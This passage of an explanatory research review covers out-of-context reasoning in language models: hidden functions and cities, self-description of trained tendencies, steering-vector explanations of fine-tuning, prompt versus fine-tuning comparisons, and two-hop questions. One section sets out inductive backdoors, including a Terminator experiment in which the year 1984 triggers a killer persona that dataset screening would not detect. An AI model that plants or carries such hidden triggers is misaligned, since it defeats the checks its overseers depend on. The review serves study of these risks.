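The model could also name an input that would produce a given output, although training had only shown inputs before outputs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the Reversal Curse didn't prevent this because it applies to arbitrary links between new names, whereas a model that has identified a function can invert it with skills from pretraining. Combining two hidden functions was much harder. On functions that it had seen only in single pairs, the model beat the baseline by 20% when adding or subtracting their outputs, but by only 6% when applying one function after the other. These combination tests were also the only ones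 whose format had appeared in training.

### Cities, coins and rules without a name

In the second task, the hidden values were five large cities, each with a code name such as "City 50337". The documents gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. Treutlein and colleagues added up to 200 kilometres of error to each distance and rounded the result, so the model could not match it to a figure memorised in pretraining. When asked for a city's real name, ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 were right 56% of the time on average. On five-option questions about local food, with wrong answers taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%. Both results were well above the baselines.

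The task gave the models considerable help. The system prompt in both training and testing identified the codes as real cities, which narrowed the possible answers. The cities were also famous, because smaller places did not work. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul even if the documents included distances to nearby Turkish towns, because what the models had learned in pretraining outweighed this evidence.

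The coin task tests how much evidence a model can accumulate. Each document reports one flip of one of four coins. Two coins are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails, with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.8 for the favoured side. Even an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to tell 0.7 from 0.8 with 90% reliability. GPT-3.5 learned which side a coin favoured but could not tell a biased coin from a fair one, while GPT-4 could do both. When asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, every model leaned towards 0.8, but the models trained on 0.8 leaned more strongly. Treutlein and colleagues could use these probabilities to tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4, so the weights contained the information even though the models' answers were often wrong. However, fine-tuning had exaggerated the bias, and all the models behaved as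 if a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads had a chance above 0.9.

In these tasks, every hidden value has a name that the model can associate with what it learns. Treutlein and colleagues removed the names in a task called Mixture of Functions. For each training run, they chose two of five functions. Each document showed three inputs and outputs from one of the two, without naming it or mentioning that there were two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict these outputs almost perfectly. When it had to pick the two functions from a list of five, it did better than the baseline but poorly in absolute terms. The question followed a prompt in the training format with its outputs blanked out, so the model may have associated the information with the format instead of a name.

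The fifth task used eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1. The documents stated only whether the sum of several variables was odd or even. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct value of a single variable an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. On three of them it predicted the training data no better, so its advantage was in using the hidden value elsewhere. OpenAI does not publish how the two models differ or how its fine-tuning service works, and Treutlein and colleagues draw only a tentative conclusion about scale. They also thought models of that time were unlikely to be able to do this in situations that matter for safety, where the inferences would be far more complex.

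### Models that describe their own tendencies

The hidden value can also be a fact about the model's own behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices between a risky and a safe option. Some models were trained to always take the risky option, on data that never used the word "risk" or labelled the options. Afterwards, these models described themselves as risk-seeking, with no examples of their choices in the prompt. Models trained to take the safe option described themselves as cautious.

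This shows that the training changed how the model describes itself as well as what it chooses, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at the description. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that the model may have some access to its own tendencies, or that the training that made it choose risky options may also have made it more likely to call itself risk-seeking, without any inspection of its own workings.

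A one-word description is also easy to get right by luck, so Plunkett and colleagues asked for numbers. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The character prefers the option with the higher score

score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

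where o₁ to o₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale, and ω₁ to ω₅ are weights drawn at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character and never showed them a weight.

They then had each model make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights those choices implied. In separate prompts, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those implied by the fine-tuned model's choices.

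| Model that gives the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned on choices, then on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as the main explanation, because the original models would have the same common sense. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Extra training on correct reports improved reports about characters whose weights were not part of that training. It also improved reports about characters who appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This second gain is harder to interpret because the model already had these preferences and might guess many of them from what people usually want.

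Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Their design also ties each set of preferences to a character's name, such as "Macbeth", much as the function task ties a function to the name gtipfi. The model has to recover five coefficients instead of two.

### Identities and triggers that the data only imply

Evans also counts three experiments from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) as inductive out-of-context reasoning. In the first, a model is fine-tuned on 90 biographical details that match Adolf Hitler, such as a love of Wagner's music. Each detail is harmless, and none identifies him on its own. The model takes on Hitler's persona and behaves worse on subjects the data don't cover. The result resembles emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly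 in general, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data with no visible connection to them.

The other two experiments concern backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, and an attacker would normally create one by training a model on the trigger and the behaviour together. With an inductive backdoor, the training data contain neither, and the model infers both by generalising. In the Terminator experiment, the model trains on the benevolent goals of the machine in the second film. If a prompt then gives the year as 1984, when the first film takes place and the machine is a killer, the model adopts the killer's goals. In the experiment on US presidents, each prompt contains a code that stands for a president, and the model learns to answer as that president would. In some training runs, it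 also responds correctly to the codes of presidents left out of the training data.

Someone screening these datasets for dangerous content would struggle to find anything to remove. Nothing in the Terminator data connects 1984 with violence. The model learned that connection in pretraining, and fine-tuning makes it relevant by leading the model towards one character.

### Inferring an explanation from its effects

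In the experiments above, the observations are in the training data and the model has to find the pattern. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, put general facts in the training data and asked the model which of them explains some observations. Abduction is inference to the best explanation. If A would lead to B, and B has happened, A becomes more likely, although something else may have caused B.

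Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin, which they took from Berglund and colleagues, answers in German. Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong. Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data had 300 questions and answers about each chatbot but no samples of its replies. The test prompt contained a conversation in which the assistant had already replied in one of these ways, and the user then asked the assistant its name and how it behaves.

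After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and almost never gave the name of another chatbot. But it also called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when the conversation contained no earlier replies, so much of that 84% could reflect a tendency to give this name anyway. GPT-4o did not reliably identify either of the other two chatbots, and after seeing replies full of vowels it called itself Axolotl less often than before. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. Imran and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did better because it is larger, but one success across two models is weak evidence for this.

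Their second experiment put the observations into training as well. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven stages on replies with an increasing share of words beginning with vowels, from 30–40% in the first stage to over 90% in the last. The version that had already learned the chatbot descriptions reached an average share of 50% after four stages, while a version without them needed all seven. Similarly, in the earlier reinforcement-learning experiment, a model that had read about Pangolin discovered the reward for German.

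It is less clear whether the model had worked out that it was turning into Axolotl. It gave that name more often after the first two stages, then less and less often, and by the sixth stage less often than at the start, even though its behaviour kept moving towards Axolotl's. Imran and colleagues suggest forgetting as one possible reason, since each stage of fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned earlier. The descriptions made no significant difference to how quickly GPT-4o mini learned.

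### Fine-tuning as the addition of one vector

A model that trains on pairs of numbers and then describes a function in words seems to have studied its data and drawn a conclusion. Wang and colleagues found a simpler mechanism in several of these tasks. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and a common fine-tuning method called LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices B and A. For an input vector x, the layer's output changes from

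Wx to Wx + BAx

The added vector BAx depends on x, so it could be quite different at every token. Wang and colleagues trained such corrections in a single layer and compared the added vectors at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along the same line. In other words,

BAx ≈ c(x) · v

where v is one fixed vector and c(x) is a number that sets its strength and sign. Fine-tuning had in effect learned a steering vector, which is a fixed vector that someone adds to a model's internal state to push its behaviour in some direction.

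When Wang and colleagues discarded the correction and added only the vector, the model still showed some out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably. They also trained vectors from scratch, without LoRA, on the tasks with risky choices, hidden cities and hidden functions, including 3x + 2. These vectors did at least as well as LoRA on questions about the hidden value. They added the vector only at the tokens of the code name for the cities and functions, and only at the last token before the answer for the risk task.

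Their explanation, like that of the critics of the word "reasoning", is that fine-tuning activates a concept the model already has, such as caution or a particular city. Training on the gtipfi documents would favour such a vector because, if it sits at the name's position and makes later layers treat gtipfi as "multiply by three and add two", it lowers the loss on every document. The updates from different documents therefore push in the same direction. Memorising each input and output separately could also lower the loss, but each such change would help with only one pair. When someone later asks what gtipfi computes, the same vector is present at the name, so the model can describe the function without having been trained to describe it.

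For the risk task, the vector's meaning is partly interpretable. Wang and colleagues took the vector from a model trained on safe choices and scored it against the vocabulary, as if it were the network's final output. The ten best matches included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian.

Bozoukov and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for self-description in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. A rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, was enough to make a model describe the behaviour it had learned, and a single steering vector reproduced the full effect. They found separate representations of self-knowledge for different domains, not a universal one. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) builds on these findings by training a model to turn such vectors into accurate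 reports.

### Results that the vector does not explain

Some of Wang and colleagues' own measurements fit poorly with the idea that fine-tuning simply activates an existing concept. The obvious vector for a hidden city is the difference between the model's internal states at "London" and "City 12345". Adding that difference in an early layer also works, but the vectors that training finds are almost unrelated to it. Training from a different random start gives another vector. Apparently, many directions can have the same effect, and outside the risk task their meaning could not be read from the vocabulary.

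Wang and colleagues also tested a backdoor in which the model takes risks only when a trigger is present. A fixed vector produced this conditional behaviour almost perfectly, even though the vector is the same with and without the trigger. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that it attends to the trigger when there is one. When they restored the original queries in all layers, the effect disappeared. Neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor, although the models of Betley, Bao and colleagues sometimes could. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* cites this work as evidence that self-description degrades when a trigger controls the behaviour. Because LoRA also failed, the experiment cannot show whether a vector is too simple to produce such reports or whether this model never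 learned to make them.

Wang and colleagues did not test the coins, the odd-or-even sums or the unnamed mixtures of functions. A single vector also does not account for a model that learns 19 functions or the tastes of 100 characters at once. Such a model would need a different vector for each name and a way to select the right one, which is more like a lookup table than a single fixed vector. One vector might still explain the Terminator result if it pushes the model towards the character and the date in the prompt selects the film, much as the trigger worked in the risk experiment, but that is a conjecture. All of Wang and colleagues' measurements come from one 12-billion-parameter model with LoRA in the feed-forward blocks only. When they applied LoRA to every layer instead, the model could barely answer the city and function questions, probably because it overfitted the training data.

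### Inference during training and inference in the forward pass

Two processes can contribute to a correct answer in these tests. One combines the evidence from many documents, and the other uses the result to answer a question. For the functions and cities, the steering vectors indicate that the first process happens during training. The vector is fixed before anyone asks a question and is the same for every question about the city, so it must already contain whatever identifies the city as London. The coin results also suggest that the model combines the evidence during training. A model could in theory memorise a hundred flips and count them when the question arrives, but Treutlein and colleagues consider such recall within a forward pass unlikely, partly because GPT-3.5 did worse when the documents were in its prompt.

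The number of layers in the network does not limit the inference that happens during training. Training on the function task took 1,500 successive updates, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, whereas a forward pass has only a few dozen layers. A model's ability to infer a function from thousands of documents is therefore weak evidence of how much reasoning it can do in one pass.

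The second process happens in the forward pass, and in most of these tests it is short. To name a common dish in City 50337, the model has to get from the code to France and then to a dish. To invert a function, it has to do a small calculation. GPT-3.5 did poorly at applying one hidden function after another, which suggests that it already had trouble when an answer required two hidden values in sequence.

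In Imran and colleagues' first abduction experiment, training supplies the descriptions but the German replies appear only in the prompt, so the model has to connect them while it processes the prompt. They suggest it could do this in two ways. It might first infer the behaviour, "answers in German", and then look up which chatbot behaves like that. Or training might have given the description and the name such similar internal representations that German text activates both, with no intermediate step. To distinguish the two, they propose questions that association alone should fail, such as which chatbot would not have written these replies, or whether the assistant has the name of an amphibian.

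## The same information given in the prompt and given in training

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so anything the model learns from the prompt's facts or examples must come from computation in the forward pass. Researchers have worked out how some small networks learn this way. Other experiments have given larger models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, to compare the two. The prompt usually works better when the question only rearranges facts stated in the documents, but fine-tuning has sometimes worked better when the model has to infer a rule from many separate observations.

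### Attention heads that copy earlier patterns

Suppose a document mentions an invented person, Mira Tolland, and later repeats "Mira". A model that never saw the name in training can still predict "Tolland" next, because the pair appeared earlier in the document. Two attention heads can do this together (a head is one of the attention operations that a layer runs in parallel). The first head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "Tolland" also records that "Mira" came before. At the second "Mira", the query of the second head, which is in a later layer, matches the key at "Tolland" because that key now reflects the preceding token. The second head then copies information about "Tolland" to the current position, which raises the probability that the model predicts "Tolland".

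*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls the second head an induction head. They find these heads by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When a token appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token. The sequence is random, so the model cannot have memorised in training which token comes next. The mechanism needs two layers, so one-layer models do not have it.

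Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. An architectural change that shifted when the heads could form also shifted the improvement. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They suggest that similar heads match patterns that are alike but not identical, and that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

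Later work partly fills this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it could also use the context in some other way. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from "function vector" heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate, although the two kinds are correlated.

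### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Copying works when the right continuation has already appeared in the text, but not when the prompt gives pairs of numbers and then a new number, because the number paired with it isn't in the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can predict the missing number by doing the arithmetic of a training step.

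Take a prompt with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3. Both pairs fit y = 2x, so the answer should be 6. Gradient descent would find this by starting with a model y = wx, setting w to 0, and reducing the squared error over the N examples:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step with learning rate η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

With η = 0.2, the first step gives Δw = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The model then predicts 3 for the input 3, which is half the right answer.

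An attention layer can produce the same prediction without computing w. Suppose that each example occupies one position, with its x as the key and its y as the value, and that the query is 3. The products of the query with the keys are 3 and 6. Von Oswald and colleagues leave out softmax, the step that makes attention weights sum to one, so their attention is "linear". The layer multiplies each score by the corresponding value, adds the results and scales the total by η/N:

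0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3

Both calculations add up the same products in a different order. The layer can also update the examples by subtracting from each y the value predicted after the step, which leaves 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. A second layer of the same kind uses these remainders to add 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, so the prediction rises to 4.5. A third layer brings it to 5.25. In this construction each layer performs one step, so the depth of the network limits how many steps fit into a forward pass.

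The learning rate is part of the network's weights, so a prompt can't adjust it. With η = 0.4, one layer would answer 6 exactly. But if the examples were (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, that layer would answer 24. The layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained had this weakness too. Their errors grew quickly on inputs larger than those in training, just as they did for actual gradient descent with a fixed learning rate.

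They trained these layers on a stream of new regression problems, mostly with ten examples and ten input numbers per example. The training rewarded only accurate predictions, but a single linear attention layer ended up making almost the same predictions as one gradient step, and its weights matched the hand-built construction after rescaling. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for linear regression data, the best possible single linear attention layer implements one gradient step.

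The construction assumes that x and y share a position, but in ordinary text they would be separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Its first layer had apparently learned to copy each pair into a single position, like the first head in the "Mira Tolland" example.

### From regression to language models

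These networks were small and trained only on regression, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain just a limited part of in-context learning in full transformers. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) objects that such studies train networks explicitly to learn from context, which ordinary pretraining does not do, and that the hand-built weights do not resemble those of real language models. In tests on LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The paper concludes that the equivalence of the two "remains an open hypothesis".

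The point about order is weaker than it looks, because gradient descent ignores order only if it uses all the examples in each step. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) notes that applying gradient descent to one example after another removes the discrepancy. It also mentions a proof that a transformer could carry out a training step of a smaller transformer in a single forward pass, but reports no known evidence that real models do this.

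The regression results therefore show that a forward pass can fit a rule to examples, but not how often large models do so by this method. Even if they did, a prompt and fine-tuning could still lead to different generalisations. The gradient step in the example above adjusts w, the single number in a tiny implicit model, while fine-tuning adjusts the weights of the language model itself.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in training documents

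In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on documents containing invented facts. They compared it with a copy without this fine-tuning that had the same documents in its prompt. They scored each question by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to several possible answers, which the prompt did not list. The model could not write a chain of thought in either condition.

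| Dataset | What the documents state | What the test asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | Names followed by descriptions, from the Reversal Curse study | The name, given the description | Prompt nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
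| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | How troff and yomp are related | Prompt much better, fine-tuning above chance |
| Knowledge hierarchy | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for the real ones | Reversals, syllogisms, and inferences about categories with only one stated fact | Prompt moderately better, except for almost no gain on the last type |

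The near-zero score on celebrities is below chance, which was about 25% because each question had four possible names. The original model scored close to chance. The celebrity data also included a second group of people whose names appeared at the end of some sentences. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce in that position, whatever the description. The score reflects this bias as well as the missing reverse link.

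In the knowledge hierarchy, fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could infer these from related facts. If the documents say that birds include eagles, and elsewhere that eagles have wings, the second fact can support the conclusion that eagles are a type of bird. The link is only an association, since other things have wings too. Something similar may explain part of the success on syllogisms, because a few valid forms happen to match simple word patterns.

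The prompt's advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons, possibly because of the nonsense words themselves. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with invented words, performance with the documents in the prompt dropped considerably. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, putting the documents in the prompt worked worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, so their general conclusion relies on other studies that found the separate effects in other models.

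Attention may explain why reversals are easier in the prompt. If a name comes before a description, the positions that hold the description can collect information about the name. When a later question repeats the description, the model can match it to those positions and retrieve the name. If the model learned the fact through fine-tuning instead, the prompt contains no such positions.

### An earlier test with birth years

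Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found an even larger gap in models that are now several generations old, in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They invented people with birth years between 1991 and 2010 and fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat until it correctly answered over 90% of questions about the training facts. They then asked new questions that each required two facts. The table gives percentage accuracy on the three simpler tasks.

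| Question | Guessing | Facts in separate training documents | Facts in the same training document | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two people with known birth years share a year? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| What is someone's birth year, given a person born in the same year? | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 |
| Do two people share a year, if each shares it with a third? | 50.0 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 |

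Results were similar on three harder tasks, which involved older and younger people, and with four other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Putting both facts in one training document hardly helped. Training on 10,000 examples of the inference itself raised accuracy to only 56% to 60% on the two yes-or-no questions. It is unsurprising that more practice made little difference, since the model could already make these inferences from a prompt.

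Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write down the relevant facts before answering. Accuracy on the first question rose to 93.5%, and the model recalled the birth years correctly 89.8% of the time. On the other two questions, accuracy stayed near chance and the model never retrieved the right relation. A chain of thought seems to help only if the model can recall the facts it needs.

The failed retrieval has been linked to the Reversal Curse, but the format of the training data may also have contributed. The model learned relations from questions such as whether XenoGlimmer and MeadowGlitter were born in the same year. Both names were in the question, so the model never had to produce one from the other until it was tested.

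### Training on a model's own inferences

Since models can draw more conclusions from documents in a prompt than from the same documents in training, developers can have a model write these conclusions down and add them to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the local version, a model receives one sentence and writes rephrasings and reversals of it. Given "trillips are taller than zax", it might write "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global version, the model receives the whole dataset followed by one document, and writes what it can infer by combining that document with the others.

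Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset worked nearly as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals. It did better than prompting on the syllogisms overall and on many of the knowledge hierarchy tests. It also helped Flash-8B. It even improved performance on questions that only reworded a training fact. The local method resembles the reverse training of Golovneva and colleagues, but a language model writes the new text, so it can also add conclusions that mechanically reordering words would not produce. Lampinen and colleagues credit an earlier technique called deductive closure training with much the same idea.

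The inferences helped more when each sentence was a separate training example. In a document that states a fact and then its reversal, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so training on the second changes the weights very little. When the sentences are separated, the model can't see one while predicting the other, so it has to learn to predict each from its weights.

This remedy helps a fine-tuned model answer more questions, but that is weak evidence that the model reasons better out of context. The reasoning happens before fine-tuning, in text that a model writes and developers can read. The fine-tuned model may then only need to recall a conclusion stated explicitly in its training documents.

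Another experiment separates what a model learns in training from how it reasons when it answers. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure that transforms mathematical expressions by unfamiliar rules, such as turning "sin" into "meep". With eight training examples, fine-tuning worked better if a line identifying the types of function involved came before each answer. Moving the line after the answer removed the benefit. The training documents contained the same information in both cases, but the model wrote the line before answering only in the first case, so most of the gain probably came from a short chain of thought at test time. The lines that helped were written by a simple program, and similar lines written by a language model did not help.

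### Tasks on which training does better

*Connecting the Dots* reports the opposite ranking. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their fine-tuning documents, chosen for their relevance to the question, in GPT-3.5's prompt and did not allow a chain of thought. On all five tasks, the model did worse on average than it did after fine-tuning. It beat the baselines on both function tasks, but not on the hidden cities, the coins or the odd-or-even sums.

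This comparison favours training in several ways. The fine-tuned models saw up to 32,000 relevant documents for a single question in the odd-or-even task, and about 5,000 in the function task. Treutlein and colleagues designed the tasks to demonstrate learning from fine-tuning and did not try to optimise the prompts. GPT-3.5 was also a weak in-context learner by later standards. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 at identifying the hidden cities from the prompt, though still not as well as a fine-tuned model.

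Increasing the number of documents in the prompt from 10 to 200 improved GPT-3.5's results little or not at all, although 200 were in principle more than enough for the linear functions and the coins. A shortage of examples therefore does not seem to be the main problem. GPT-3.5 apparently could not make full use of the evidence within the forward pass.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks are difficult in different ways. A reversal or a syllogism depends on one or two statements, which attention can find in the prompt. No single document identifies a hidden city, so a model given the documents in its prompt has to combine several distances in one forward pass. Fine-tuning can spread that work over many updates. This explanation fits most of the evidence, with one exception. When GPT-3.5 had to infer two hidden functions and apply one after the other, it did better with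 the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to make the comparison more even. They used invented languages, in which a grammar generates strings of tokens such as digits. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the same 1 to 1,024 strings in the prompt and in fine-tuning. They chose the best number of training passes for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions for the prompt. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to invalid ones, including some made by changing a few tokens in valid strings. This avoids comparing raw losses, which differ between prompting and fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to how well the model has learned the language.

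Fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. On strings from a different language, the two did equally well, and both worked only when that language was close to the original. In-context learning varied much more between models and depended on which tokens the language used. Ghosh and colleagues attribute many of the conflicts in earlier studies to unequal conditions, such as different numbers of examples or only a single pass of fine-tuning. The task also matters, because fine-tuning generalised better to new types of data when they used a dataset of ordinary English sentences instead. Their languages have grammar but no meaning, so learning them is closer to the function tasks in *Connecting the Dots* than to learning facts about celebrities.

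### Examples, wording and written steps

Adding examples tends to help fine-tuning more than prompting. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with mathematical expressions, performance from the prompt stayed nearly constant as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily from a lower starting point. A study that uses only a few examples will therefore tend to favour prompting.

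Lampinen and colleagues found that documents began to interfere with one another as the prompt grew, so for the largest datasets they included only about an eighth of the documents in the prompt. Prompting still did better than fine-tuning in most tests. Using fewer documents may be reasonable for a dataset with many repeated facts, but it means that the prompt and the fine-tuning data did not match exactly.

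The wording of the documents also affects fine-tuning. Each nonsense comparison appeared ten times, with a new introductory phrase each time but the same central statement. The Pangolin experiments suggest that real paraphrases would have improved fine-tuning, and some of the gain from the model-written inferences may come from their more varied wording. Paraphrasing cannot explain the whole difference, since the celebrity reversals failed even with paraphrases.

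In their main tests, neither Treutlein and colleagues nor Lampinen and colleagues let the model reason in writing about the documents in its prompt. A chain of thought would probably help most on tasks such as the hidden functions, but Treutlein and colleagues leave that test to future work. Their results show only how GPT-3.5 compares with its fine-tuned versions when both must answer immediately, not whether a model generally learns more from a prompt or from training.

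## Questions that require two facts and an immediate answer

A two-hop question is the simplest test in which one lookup depends on the result of another. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. Researchers can check that the model knows each fact by asking for it separately, and that it can combine the two by letting it write out its steps. If it fails only when it must answer immediately, it probably can't combine the facts without writing. Such questions are also easy to produce, because a program can chain entries from a database of facts. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) also connects them to the safety concern about plans that nobody can read.

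### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2023) gave the failure a measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only questions for which it knows both facts. Suppose that a model receives 100 two-hop questions. When asked for the single facts separately, it gets both right for 60 of the questions. Of those 60 two-hop questions, it answers 36 correctly and 24 incorrectly, so

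compositionality gap = 24 / 60 = 40%

The other 40 questions do not count, even if the model answers some of them correctly. In the GPT-3 family, the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Larger models answered more of the single-fact questions correctly but were no better at combining those facts.

Even when the gap is 40%, the model may not have reasoned its way to the other 60%. Many documents mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so a model could learn to associate the song with her without using Lennon as the link. A right answer that comes from memory or some other shortcut is a spurious success. This is always possible with real facts, so Balesni and colleagues used invented ones.

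### Two invented facts in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues' dataset contains 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names are odd because they chose words that Llama 3 treats as single tokens, so Llama produces the whole answer in one forward pass.

Each triplet could supply four kinds of training example. Two were questions about a single fact, the marriage or the birthplace. The other two asked in which city Russ's spouse was born, and the answer either gave the city immediately or named Hay first. Balesni and colleagues wrote every example in 30 paraphrases. For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, the training data included all four kinds, to encourage the model to learn a general way of combining facts. For the remaining 243 "undemonstrated" triplets, it included only the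 single-fact questions. The total was

450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 examples

The test consisted of two-hop questions about the undemonstrated triplets. To give the answer "Showing", a model had to combine two facts that it had seen only in separate documents.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could name the spouse first. (GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini at this, possibly because of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.) When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance, and Llama got nothing right.

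As in the Reversal Curse study, Balesni and colleagues checked for partial learning by comparing the loss on the correct city with the loss on a city drawn at random from the test answers. For both open models, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. Llama's immediate answers still stayed at chance when the training data left out either the written-out reasoning or all the two-hop examples.

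### Two failed remedies

Suppose a model has learned that Russ is married to Hay, and where Hay was born. To answer immediately where Russ's spouse was born, the model must recall the marriage first and then the birthplace. It can't do this if it stores the birthplace in earlier layers than the marriage. Balesni and colleagues tried to prevent this by forcing the model to store marriages in earlier layers than birthplaces, but its immediate answers did not improve.

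They also tried to make the model work out the spouse's name internally, by adding a term to the training loss:

L = L(next token) + c × L(bridge)

In one version, the added term used the logit lens, which treats an internal state as the network's final one to see which words it would predict. The term penalised the model if the state did not predict "Hay". The other version rewarded similarity between the internal state and the vector that represents "Hay" at the network's input. The constant c was 0.01 in the first version and 0.1 in the second.

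Both versions failed. The added loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on new ones, so the model had learned to produce the right spouse only for the training questions. The experiment therefore didn't really test whether a model could find the city once it had the right spouse in its internal state. Balesni and colleagues also point out that the added loss rewarded the model for producing the bridge entity but not for using it in another lookup.

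### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama could answer some of the two-hop questions immediately once each training document contained both facts about a triplet, with the marriage always first. It also succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts in random order, along with those about ten other triplets.

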